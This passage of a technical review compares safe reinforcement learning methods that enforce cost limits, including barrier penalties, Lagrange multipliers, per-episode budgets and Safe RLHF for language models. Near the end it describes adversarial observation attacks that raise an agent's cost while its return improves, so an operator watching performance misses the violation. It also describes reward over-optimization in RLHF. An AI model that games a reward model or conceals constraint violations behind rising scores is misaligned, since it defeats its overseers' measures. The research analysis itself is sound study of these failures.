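where the designer chooses the positive number t. As the average cost approaches the limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so no gain in return can justify reaching it. The effective price of one more unit of cost is

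1/(t(d − J_C))

With a limit of 25 and t = 1, the barrier's marginal penalty is 0.05 at a cost of 5, 0.1 at a cost of 15 and 1 at a cost of 24. Unlike PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier, this penalty depends only on the current cost.

In the two-route example, the cost settles where this price equals 0.1, which is 10/t below the limit:

| t | Average cost | Return | Return given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 2 |
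| 1 | 15 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 24 | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 24.9 | 8.49 | 0.01 |

Liu, Ding and Liu prove that with one constraint, if training finds the best policy for the barrier objective, that policy's return J_R is at most 1/t below the best permitted return. The policy also maximizes the Lagrangian L when the multiplier equals the barrier's slope at the policy's cost. This slope times the distance to the limit is 1/t, so L equals J_R + 1/t. The highest L at any multiplier is at least the best permitted return, so J_R + 1/t is too.

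The distance from the limit depends on the slope of the frontier. With t = 1, the cost settles 10 units below the limit if the slope is 0.1 but only 1 unit below if the slope is 1. The barrier therefore leaves a wide margin where reducing the cost sacrifices little reward, but where it sacrifices more, the margin may be too narrow to absorb noise.

Training must start from a policy whose cost is below the limit, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. A program that used the multiplier formula anyway would get a negative multiplier and reward the agent for incurring cost. In the method's own Point Gather experiment, where a robot collects apples and must avoid bombs, the untrained policy hit about 0.8 bombs per episode, above the limit of 0.1. Liu, Ding and Liu write that training must first satisfy a violated constraint, but the algorithm they list has no separate step for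 doing so.

Noise causes a similar problem near the limit. If the true cost is 24 and the standard error is 3.5, the measured cost will often be above 25. Even at a true cost of 20, measurements one standard error above and below it give penalty weights that differ by a factor of almost six. A larger t reduces the loss of return but, as *CSPO* notes, also makes the objective steeper near the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) addresses instability near the limit by adding an incentive to stay within it and increasing the penalty gradually.

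On three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, the barrier method had higher return and lower cost than CPO. The Lagrangian method matched the barrier method on one task after a search for good settings, but varied more during training. In another test, Liu, Ding and Liu raised the Point Gather limit to 1, which was loose enough that constrained agents had nearly as much return as unconstrained ones. CPO's cost rose to about 1, while the barrier method's fell to about 0.25. They conclude that CPO actively pushes cost to the limit. But CPO has no term that rewards cost, so its cost may have risen because nothing penalized hitting bombs while it was under the limit. The barrier method penalizes cost at every level.

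### A lower limit or a steadier multiplier

Recent benchmarks include both remedies but don't compare them directly. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) trained agents that act on camera images. PPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed close to each limit they tried but fluctuated too much to meet it consistently, and stricter limits lowered its reward. With PID control, the agents met the limits consistently and most often outperformed the other methods. They did not test whether PPO-Lagrangian with a small margin would have done as well.

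Spoor and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. If the real limit is 25, their gradient-updated agents trained to a limit of 10 had a margin of 15, and their PI-controlled agents trained to a limit of 25 had no margin. The last column assumes that final costs are normally distributed across seeds.

| Task | Gradient update, limit 10: return | Cost | PI control, limit 25: return | Cost | PI runs over 25 |
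|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 42.43 | 9.61 | 46.10 | 23.37 | 40% |
| PointGoal1 | 6.62 | 9.06 | 24.73 | 30.84 | nearly all |
| PointButton1 | 0.47 | 7.78 | 5.41 | 24.85 | 49% |
| PointPush1 | 0.59 | 8.88 | 5.49 | 20.36 | 8% |

The lower limit made costs above 25 very unlikely, but it removed most of the return on three of the four tasks. This was not a fair test of either remedy, because a margin of 15 is much larger than these agents needed and the PI controller was probably too slow.

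A fairer test would give each method the smallest margin that keeps 95% of its checkpoints under the real limit, and compare returns. The two remedies work together, because a steadier multiplier allows a smaller margin. If PID control reduced the standard deviation of the checkpoints' costs from 5 to 2, the margin could shrink from about 8 to 3. That would add about 5 units of return on PointGoal1 but almost none on PointCircle1, where lowering the limit would be the simpler choice.

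## Policies that can see their remaining budget

A lower limit or a steadier multiplier controls the average cost, but an average of 25 still allows many high-cost episodes. In the two-route example, the best permitted policy averages 25, yet 62.5% of its episodes have a cost of 40. Because costs cannot be negative, the share of episodes with a cost of x or more is at most 25/x, so up to half of all episodes could have a cost of 50.

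A designer can instead apply the limit to every episode. In the two-route example this rules out the shortcut, just as a limit of zero would. In longer tasks, the agent must account for the cost it has already incurred, which the usual observations leave out. Several methods therefore give the policy its remaining budget as an extra input.

### How cost varies between episodes

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, trained agents to balance a double pendulum with a cost limit of 40. CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO both met the limit on average, but they learned to favor reward from some starting positions and low cost from others. Costs therefore varied widely between episodes, and a few episodes resembled those of an agent trained without a constraint. A limit on average cost encourages this because the agent can incur cost where it brings the most reward.

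Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, measured the spread in three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25. They trained three agents per task and tested each for 10 episodes. For TRPO-Lagrangian, they reported the average cost and the average over the worse half of episodes, which together determine the average over the better half:

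| Task | All episodes | Worse half | Better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 74.7 | 140.1 | 9.3 |
| PointGoal1 | 27.1 | 49.0 | 5.1 |
| HopperVelocity | 15.1 | 15.2 | 15.0 |

On PointGoal1, the average cost is close to the limit, but the worse half of episodes had almost ten times the cost of the better half. Sorting ten noisy episodes always produces some gap, though rarely one this large. The agents' return was −1.57, so they had not learned to reach goals, and a competent agent's costs might be spread differently. On HopperVelocity, every episode had nearly the same cost, probably because the robot repeats the same gait each time.

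### Long violations and scattered ones

Two episodes with the same total cost can also differ in how their unsafe steps are arranged. A robot has a cost of 25 whether it clips the edges of 25 hazards for one step each or sits inside a single hazard for 25 steps. Eckel and colleagues consider the long violation more harmful. They also think the agent learns less from it, because steps near the edge of a hazard show where the boundary lies.

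Their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), measures the longest violations during training:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.

2. For each batch of episodes, keep only the largest of these values.

3. Within each third of training, average the highest values. The published results use the top 10% of batches.

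In a 1,000-step episode, 25 consecutive unsafe steps give a value of 0.025, and 25 isolated ones give 0.001.

On PointCircle1, the Lagrangian version of SAC spent 33% of its training steps in violation, compared with 17% for TRPO-Lagrangian. But its EMCC in the last third of training was 0.21, compared with 0.58 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC explored more safely in this respect. However, the comparison is biased toward SAC because its batches contained one episode each and TRPO's contained 20. If one episode in 20 has a long violation, about 64% of TRPO's batches will include such an episode, compared with 5% of SAC's.

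A policy that always breaks the limit can also have a low EMCC. Eckel and colleagues built a simple task, Circle2D, in which the agent should go around an unsafe region to reach the best safe position. At three of its four difficulty levels, TRPO-Lagrangian drove straight through the region. Its cost was about 9 against a limit of 5, but it had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in the last third of training. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so nine consecutive unsafe steps give an EMCC of 0.18, the value they measured at one of these levels. EMCC is therefore useful only alongside the total cost. It also doesn't record whether the longest violation came early or late in the episode.

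### Sauté RL: a budget for every episode

Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", applies the limit to each episode separately. The program keeps track of the remaining budget z, which starts at the limit d. After each step with cost c, it updates

z ← (z − c)/γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for cost. Sootla and colleagues set γ_c to 1 in their experiments, so the program simply subtracts each cost. It also divides z by d, so that the policy always starts with a value of 1.

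The policy observes the remaining budget, z, along with its other inputs. The agent receives the normal reward while z is zero or more, and a fixed penalty at every step once z is negative. Because costs are never negative, an agent that exceeds its budget cannot bring z back to zero within the same episode.

Suppose the budget is 3 and the penalty is −10. The agent earns 1 for a safe step and 2 for a step through a hazard, which has a cost of 1:

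| Step | Budget before | Cost | Budget after | Normal reward | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 |

The normal rewards add up to 12, but the training rewards add up to −10. If the agent had taken a safe step at step 6, it would have ended with a total of 11 and a budget of zero. Eight safe steps would have earned only 8 and left the whole budget unused. The best policy here spends exactly 3. (Under this formula, an overrun on the last step goes unpunished unless the program checks the budget after the step.)

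This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, so any standard algorithm can train the agent without a multiplier. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and some policy has a finite expected penalty, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one. A large finite penalty only approximates this guarantee. In their double pendulum tests, penalties of 10,000 or more produced extra outliers, which they attribute to numerical problems.

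### Why the policy needs to observe its budget

A second paper by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), describes two safe paths that cross inside a hazard. Suppose the cost limit is 25. One path incurs a cost of 20 before the crossing and 5 after it, and the other incurs 5 before and 20 after. Each path totals 25, but an agent that switches from the first to the second at the crossing incurs 40. To choose correctly there, the agent has to know how much cost it has already incurred.

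Sootla and colleagues tested the effect of seeing the remaining budget by hiding it from the policy while keeping the penalty. On the double pendulum, cost fell well below the budget and return dropped considerably. They suggest that the agent left a margin because it could not tell how much it had spent. On a single pendulum, hiding the budget made little difference. Every episode started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given time was similar across episodes and the agent had less need to observe it.

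When the agent could see its remaining budget, it used most of it on the double pendulum. The cost limit was 40, and the average cost was between 37.7 and 38.4 for penalties from 10 to 100,000, which left 4% to 6% of the budget unused. At each penalty, the 5th percentile of episode cost was at least 35.9 and the 95th percentile was at most 39.7.

Agents left much more of the budget unused in other tasks. A robot arm that had to avoid an unsafe region had an average cost of 4.5 during training, out of a budget of 10. A Point robot that had to reach a goal near a large fixed hazard had an average cost of 0.19 out of 20. At least 99% of its episodes had no cost, so those that did must have averaged at least 19.

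The budget of 20 in the Point task was probably too small to be useful. An agent trained without a constraint had an average cost of 16.2, but at least a tenth of its episodes had a cost of 52 or more. If crossing the hazard has a cost of about 52, a budget of 20 is too small to allow it, just as a budget of 25 is too small to allow the shortcut in the two-route example. The Lagrangian version of TRPO had an average cost of 19.2 and the same 90th percentile of 52. The limit of 20 on average cost hardly restricted it, since unconstrained agents already met that limit.

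Sauté RL agents can work with budgets other than the one used in training, because the budget is only the starting value of an input to the policy. On the double pendulum, policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although they exceeded the budget in some episodes. Policies trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within the limits more reliably.

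### Simmer: raising the budget during training

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. The Simmer method reduces them by starting with a small budget and raising it gradually. In Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, with 200 rounds of training between changes.

PI Simmer and Q Simmer are two methods that adjust the budget automatically. PI Simmer compares the measured cost with a planned schedule. If the schedule calls for 15 and the measured cost is 11, the difference of 4 raises the budget. If the cost is 25, the difference of −10 lowers it. PI control determines the size of the change, which is capped in each round. Q Simmer learns when to move between preset budgets. It is rewarded for lowering the budget after unsafe rounds and for raising it after very safe ones.

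On a pendulum task with a limit on every episode, both versions reduced the number of violating episodes, but neither removed the burst of violations at the start. A smaller starting budget shrank this burst.

The Safety Gym experiments used the fixed schedule, an average limit and a PID-controlled multiplier. They compared Simmer with ordinary PID control at a constant limit of 25, using five seeds per task:

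| Task | Simmer: return | Final cost | Unsafe steps per 1,000 in training | PID: return | Final cost | Unsafe steps per 1,000 in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 17.7 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| PointButton1 | 10.4 | 24.4 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| PointPush1 | 10.3 | 25.9 | 17.7 | 10.5 | 23.6 | 22.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 24.0 | 25.3 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 22.7 | 25.5 |
| CarButton1 | 1.9 | 26.0 | 18.1 | 1.1 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
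| CarPush1 | 8.0 | 17.6 | 14.4 | 6.7 | 19.4 | 20.1 |

Cost appears to have followed the budget throughout training. The four budgets would average 17.5 if each applied for the same length of time, and five of the six Simmer results are within one unit of that. Simmer therefore had fewer violations mainly because its budget was lower for most of the run. At the end, when the budget was 25, its average cost was about 25 on every task except CarPush1.

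Simmer's policy observed its remaining budget and the PID policy did not, but their final average costs were similar. This fits the theory, because under an average limit the multiplier penalizes every unit of cost equally, however much the agent has already incurred, and a policy without memory can reach the best return. Sootla and colleagues nevertheless argue that observing the budget is often crucial under an average limit too. In their pendulum and fixed-hazard tasks, it made training more stable and reduced violations. This is probably because learning is easier when the agent can see at every step how close it is to a violation.

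These results give the average cost over several rounds, so they do not show how much budget was left at the end of individual episodes.

### The Constrained Decision Transformer

A policy can also learn to use a budget from recorded episodes alone. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the actions in such recordings. Its inputs are the last 10 steps and two targets: the reward still to be collected and the cost still allowed. If the targets start at 80 and 10, and the first step brings a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, they become 78 and 9.

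In the recorded episodes, the cost target at each step is the cost that the agent went on to incur. An agent trained by simple imitation therefore learns to match the target, so when given a target of 10, it copies episodes that cost 10. It also has no way to resolve conflicting reward and cost targets, such as a reward that no recorded episode achieved at the given cost.

Liu and colleagues address such conflicts between the reward and cost targets by relabelling episodes. Suppose the targets are a reward of 90 and a cost of 10, but the best recorded episode with a cost of at most 10 has a reward of 70 and a cost of 8. They add a copy of that episode to the training data with starting targets of 90 and 10. In the copy, the agent ends with 20 units of reward uncollected and 2 units of cost unused. The relabelled copies teach the policy that it may fall short of the reward target and need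 not use the whole cost budget.

They tested the agents with a cost limit of 10, using three seeds and 20 episodes per seed. For comparison, they trained another policy to imitate only the safe recordings. Returns are on a scale from 0 for the worst recorded episode to 100 for the best:

| Task | Transformer: return | Cost | Safe imitation: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 89.8 | 8.3 | 80.6 | 6.4 |
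| Car-Circle | 89.5 | 8.5 | 78.2 | 7.4 |
| Car-Run | 99.0 | 4.5 | 97.2 | 0.1 |
| Drone-Circle | 73.0 | 8.8 | 66.5 | 5.6 |
| Drone-Run | 63.6 | 5.8 | 32.7 | 0.0 |

On average, the transformer left 12% to 55% of its budget unused. The largest unused share was on Car-Run, where incurring more cost barely increased return. Without the relabelled episodes, the transformer's cost was 35% to 89% over the limit, so relabelling is needed to keep the average within the budget.

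When Liu and colleagues changed the cost target after training, the actual cost rose and fell with it and stayed below it. For targets higher than any cost in the recordings, the actual cost levelled off. They report these costs as averages, so individual episodes may have exceeded the target. Once an episode exceeds its budget, the policy receives a negative input, which never occurs in its training data, and the method has no penalty to discourage further cost.

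### Policies that observe only the limit

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the policy the chosen limit but not the cost incurred so far. This input stays the same for the whole episode, so a robot with a limit of 20 receives the same value whether it has incurred a cost of 19 or none.

Their agents collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60, then worked at 13 limits from 10 to 70. The method first learns to predict future reward and cost at any limit in this range. It then works out a target policy for each limit by making an action more likely in proportion to

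exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η)

where Q_r and Q_c are the action's predicted future reward and cost, λ is the multiplier for that limit, and η controls how far the policy may change. A single network then learns to reproduce all these target policies. A tighter limit generally means a larger λ, so the limit acts as a dial for the price of cost.

Across five tasks, the new method's average excess over the cost limit ranged from 0.23 to 3.13. The Lagrangian version of SAC, with the limit added as an input, had an excess of 5.32 to 13.24. On one task, Ant-Run, blending separate TRPO-Lagrangian policies trained for nearby limits gave a smaller excess than the new method (0.22 compared with 3.13) but earned less reward.

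Yao and colleagues found that performance changed smoothly with the limit. Their excess score ignores cost below the limit, so an agent that incurred no cost would score as well as one that exactly reached the limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's results on HalfCheetahVelocity are clearer evidence of how cost responds to the limit, because their agent's cost rose with the chosen limit.

Work from 2026 extends both approaches. *CORMA* develops the transformer method for tasks with several constraints, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a method from the same family. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* addresses tasks that never end, where even a low, steady cost would eventually exhaust a fixed budget.

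### Early or late spending

Sootla and colleagues, in both papers, and Liu and colleagues report total costs but do not measure when in an episode the agent incurs them. Yao and colleagues also report only totals in their main results.

Theoretical predictions for Sauté RL conflict. Its experiments use a reward discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps in the future counts for about 37% as much as one now, but a unit of cost uses the same amount of budget whenever it occurs. If similar shortcuts are available throughout the episode, the agent should therefore take them early.

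Unspent budget is worthless once the episode ends, however, which encourages late spending. With a cost of at most 1 per step, an agent that has 25 units and 25 steps left cannot exceed its budget, so it can ignore hazards for the rest of the episode. Uncertainty also encourages the agent to save some budget, in case a more valuable shortcut appears later. The average remaining budget at each step would show which effect is stronger, and Sauté RL already computes the remaining budget at every step.

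The Constrained Decision Transformer probably uses its cost budget at about the same times in an episode as the agents it imitates. Liu and colleagues recorded its training data from PPO agents with a PID-controlled Lagrange multiplier while gradually raising the cost limit. The multiplier weighted cost equally at every step of an episode, so those agents had no particular reason to incur it early or late.

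## Whether the policy is using up its allowance

Two explanations could account for why trained agents often end near the cost limit. The allowance explanation is that the learned policy treats permitted harm as a resource and uses it up. The training-rule explanation is that the multiplier update brings the average cost to the limit, and the policy acts in the way that scored best when training stopped. These explanations lead to different predictions, most of which can be tested with the results reported so far.

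### Testing the two explanations

A standard PPO-Lagrangian policy lacks the information it would need to manage an allowance. Its inputs don't include the limit, the multiplier or the cost so far. Ray and colleagues also used feedforward networks, which have no memory and compute each action from the current observation alone. A network with memory could roughly count its violations from the range readings, but it still wouldn't receive the limit.

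| Test | Prediction if the policy uses an allowance | Prediction if the training rule sets the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the limit and retrain | Cost follows the limit | Cost follows the limit | Cost followed the limit |
| Change the limit after training | Cost follows the limit | No change | No change is possible |
| Fix the multiplier during training | Cost stays near the limit | Cost can end far from the limit | 0.02 to 1.27 times the limit |
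| Show the policy its remaining budget | The policy uses nearly all of it | The policy uses it where training favoured that | From about 1% to 96% used |

Both explanations predict the same result if the agent is retrained at a new limit, but they predict different results if the limit changes after training. The second case needs no experiment. If a designer lowers the limit from 25 to 10 after training, the policy does not receive the new limit, so its behaviour stays the same.

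When the multiplier is fixed, the limit plays no part in training, except that people may have used it to choose the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues' fixed-multiplier agents often ended far from the intended limit. If a policy had a general tendency to use its full allowance, this training would have given it no information about how large that allowance was.

The policy's weights do retain a rate of exchange between reward and cost, not a quota. Suppose a Point robot trained among eight hazards moves to a floor with 16 hazards. A policy with a fixed rate of exchange would take shortcuts on the same terms as before, so its total cost would probably rise. A policy that kept its total cost within a quota of 25 would take fewer shortcuts. Safety Gym has denser versions of every task, and Ray and colleagues proposed moving agents between versions to see how quickly they adapt to new safety requirements.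 Measuring an agent's cost after the move, before any retraining, would show which of the two it had learned.

Policies that observe their remaining budget do treat allowed cost as a resource, in the functional sense that their actions depend on how much is left. Their designers trained them to do so by penalizing the agent only after the budget ran out. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues' agents used nearly all of their budget, but only when they could observe it. Some agents still left most of the budget unused, as the Constrained Decision Transformer did on Car-Run.

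The word "resource" can also mislead by suggesting that the agent gets something in exchange for the cost. On HopperVelocity, for example, a looser limit raised the cost but not the return. This result is better explained by a policy that is indifferent to cost than by one that accepts cost to gain return. When the multiplier is close to zero, training does little to discourage cost, so a policy can incur it for no benefit.

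If "the agent" means the policy and the multiplier update together, the agent steers its cost to the limit. But the multiplier update runs only during training, and people usually deploy the policy alone.

### The saturation argument

Even if the training rule brings the cost up to the limit, there is still the question of whether it should. Ray and colleagues defend this with a saturation argument, in which the limit is the point below which reducing cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. An agent that uses its whole allowance is then doing what its designers specified. Ray and colleagues prefer constraints to multi-objective learning because the latter has no standard way to express such a point. Spoor and colleagues make the stronger claim that a system within the limit cannot become any safer.

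The argument applies better to a motor's torque than to the costs in Safety Gym, which count steps inside hazards, contacts with fragile objects and presses of wrong buttons. Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25 in all 18 constrained tasks, and safety is unlikely to saturate at the same number in each.

Their own evaluation method also supports the opposite conclusion. They measure safety during training by the cost rate, which counts every unit of cost, and they reject measures that count only the excess over the limit because they think equal sums of cost usually represent equal amounts of risk. By that reasoning, reducing the cost from 25 to 5 removes as much risk as reducing it from 45 to 25.

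If harm continues to matter below the limit, a designer can put a permanent price on it. Let w be the amount of return that is worth giving up to avoid one unit of cost. The problem becomes

maximize J_R(π) − w·J_C(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

This requires a small change to PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier update, which becomes max(w, λ + η(J_C − d)) so that the multiplier cannot fall below w.

In the two-route example, the shortcut adds 0.1 of return per unit of cost. If w is 0.05, the shortcut is still worth taking, and the best policy still has a cost of 25. If w is 0.15, the best policy always takes the detour, at a cost of 0. On HopperVelocity, the agents trained to a limit of 400 gained only about 0.001 of return per additional unit of cost, so even a very small w would have favoured the low-cost policy.

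Choosing w brings back some of the difficulty of choosing a fixed penalty, but a mistake has milder consequences because the limit still applies if w is too low. Radiation protection rules similarly set a maximum dose for workers and also require employers to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

### Budget pacing in online advertising

Advertisers use almost the same price update as PPO-Lagrangian for a purpose that makes spending desirable. In a well-known version of budget pacing that Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur published in 2019, an automated bidder offers

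v/(1 + μ)

where v is the value of showing the advertisement and μ is the pacing multiplier. After each auction the program updates the multiplier to

max(0, μ + η(payment − target))

The target is the budget divided by the number of auctions. PPO-Lagrangian's rule is the same, but with the average cost in place of the payment and the cost limit in place of the target.

Suppose the budget is $1,000 for 10,000 auctions, so the target is $0.10 per auction. Showing the advertisement is worth $2, and the multiplier μ is 1, so the bid is $1. With a learning rate of 0.01, winning an auction at a price of $0.80 raises μ by 0.007, and losing one lowers it by 0.001. At that price, μ is steady on average if the bidder wins one auction in eight, which spends exactly its budget.

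Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, say that pacing algorithms aim to match a specified budget. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (2026) reviews work that goes further, calling a pacing multiplier "perfect" if expected spending in a round exactly meets the constraint. Baelde, who analyses safe learning and budget pacing as one feedback loop, sets aside the case of a slack limit partly because it would leave an advertiser's budget unspent.

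This comparison supports the training-rule explanation, because a pacing bidder uses up its allowance even when it consists of one adjustable number and a formula, with no learned policy.

Unused allowance has value for Balseiro and Gur's advertiser but not in PPO-Lagrangian. The advertiser wants to maximize value minus payments, so a dollar saved is worth a dollar even when the budget is ample. This is equivalent to a permanent price of w = 1. The budget constraint adds μ to that price, which is why the bid is v/(1 + μ). Even when μ is zero, the advertiser refuses to pay $3 for something worth $2. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier can also fall to zero, but training then favours any gain in return, however small, whatever its cost. This is closer to the case of an advertiser who maximizes value alone and has no other use for the money, which Gaitonde and colleagues also cover.

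An advertiser's budget is also a hard limit on total spending. A bidder who spends too early misses later opportunities, and one who saves too much may be waiting for opportunities that never come. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* calls this the spend-or-save dilemma. Because of it, no algorithm is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed multiplier on the hardest sequences of auctions. A standard PPO-Lagrangian policy doesn't face this dilemma, because nothing stops it or penalizes it more heavily once an episode's cost passes 25. Sauté RL agents do, because their budget covers a single episode.

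### No margin for disturbances

A policy whose average cost equals the limit will exceed it after any disturbance that raises its cost. In the two-route example, if a worn sensor raised the best policy's share of shortcuts from 62.5% to 64.5%, the average cost would be 25.8.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied this weakness in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They call a policy "tempting" if its return is higher than that of the best permitted policy. Every tempting policy exceeds the cost limit, because no permitted policy can have a higher return than the best permitted one. In the two-route example, the tempting policies are those that take the shortcut more than 62.5% of the time. The term refers only to returns and costs and implies nothing about what an agent wants.

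If tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy has a cost exactly equal to the limit. Liu and colleagues prove this by using a coin flip to choose between policies, as in the argument for a zero duality gap. Suppose the limit is 25, the best permitted policy has a cost of 15, and a tempting policy has a higher return and a cost of 40. An agent that followed the tempting policy in 40% of episodes and the permitted one in the rest would have an average cost of 25 and a higher return than the permitted policy, which therefore couldn't be the best. In the proof, the policy can remember the coin flip throughout the episode, though Liu and colleagues note that most environments don't require this.

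They then attacked trained agents by altering their observations. Each sensor reading could change by at most a small amount, ε, while the robot's true situation stayed the same. One attack picks the false observation that leads to the action with the highest predicted cost, and the other picks the one that leads to the action with the highest predicted reward. An attack takes about 10 milliseconds to compute. It uses the policy's own weights, so it represents a well-informed adversary rather than ordinary sensor noise.

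The maximum-reward attack can cause harm by pursuing the same goal as ordinary reinforcement learning, a higher return. If it raises the return above that of the best permitted policy, the agent is behaving like a tempting policy and must be over the cost limit. An operator who watches only task performance would miss the violation, because the return has improved.

The agents used PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. In the Run tasks, robots earn reward for speed but incur cost for going too fast or crossing a boundary. In the Circle tasks, they earn reward for driving in a circle that extends outside a safe region. ε was 0.05 for the Car robot and 0.025 for the others. Each result is an average over five training runs, with 50 test episodes per run. The last column gives the cost under the same attack for agents trained under the maximum-cost attack.

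| Task | Return, no attack | Cost, no attack | Return, maximum-reward attack | Cost, same attack | Cost after training under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.2 | 625 | 184.1 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0.0 | 359 | 78.8 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 714 | 120.7 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 296 | 89.2 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 122 | 20.0 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 232 | 80.6 | 9.0 |

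The attack raised cost on all six tasks and also raised return on four of them. On the other two, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, return fell sharply, so an operator might have noticed the attack. An older attack, which changes the agent's action as much as possible, was much less effective. It reduced reward but often left the robot too far from danger to incur much cost.

These results show that a low average cost does not protect a policy against false observations. On Car-Run, the attack raised the cost from nearly zero to 184. The results don't isolate the effect of being at the limit, because the agents' costs without an attack were between 0 and 4.6.

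Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the cost under attack. It equals the policy's cost without an attack plus a term that depends on how sharply its action probabilities change with the observation. A safety margin therefore lowers the bound by the size of the margin, but the added term can be much larger than any practical margin. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, an attack that shifts action probabilities by at most 0.1 percentage points could add up to about 28 units of discounted cost, though the true increase may be far smaller.

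Training under attack reduced the cost substantially, because the agent had to meet the limit while its observations were false. If an agent meets the limit under the strongest possible cost attack, it also meets it under any other attack of the same size. But these agents had 10% to 56% less return without an attack. Liu and colleagues add that the method takes a lot of computation and may be unstable on complex problems.

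### Language models trained with a cost limit

Developers have also used the Lagrangian method to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce responses that score well. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

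Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to −3 in the other two. Since these costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 80% of responses had a cost of −6 and the harmful 20% had a cost of +9, the average would be −3 and the model would meet the limit.

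The multiplier update differs from PPO-Lagrangian's. With a learning rate α, it is

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − limit)

At λ = 1 and α = 0.04, an average cost of 5 above the limit raises the multiplier to 1.22, and an average cost of 5 below the limit lowers it to 0.82. The multiplier never reaches zero, and it changes more slowly as it gets smaller. If the cost stayed 5 below the limit, the multiplier would take about 45 updates to fall from 1 to 0.1 and about 450 more to reach 0.01. Some penalty on harm therefore remains long after the model is within the limit, but a very small multiplier is also slow to rise if harm returns. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that also take images as input.

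Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Human raters judged 53.08% of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. Human raters and GPT-4 also judged the final model more helpful. These percentages don't show whether the average cost settled at −3, because they count harmful responses and don't include cost scores. But Dai and colleagues write that in the third round, when the model was already safe enough, training tended to maintain harmlessness instead of increasing it.

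They consider this an advantage, since a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. This repeats the saturation argument, and the same reply applies to any harmful responses that remain. Errors in the cost model add to the concern. In the third round it misjudged the safety of about 14% of test responses, and a language model can meet the limit only as the cost model measures it.

As Dai and colleagues describe it, the language model takes as input the prompt and the response so far. Like the Point robot, it receives neither the limit nor the multiplier, so this kind of training gives it no allowance to manage.

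Ted Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used constraints for a different purpose, to prevent reward over-optimization. A language model trained too long against a reward model can keep raising its score while its responses get worse by a more reliable measure. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), researchers using this method first find the score at which true quality peaks, then train the model to end at that threshold, because exceeding it makes the responses worse. The multipliers range from −1 to 1, so they can push a score down as well as up. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization* also reports that the original way of bounding the multipliers made them respond too slowly, so they stayed high too long after the model met a constraint.

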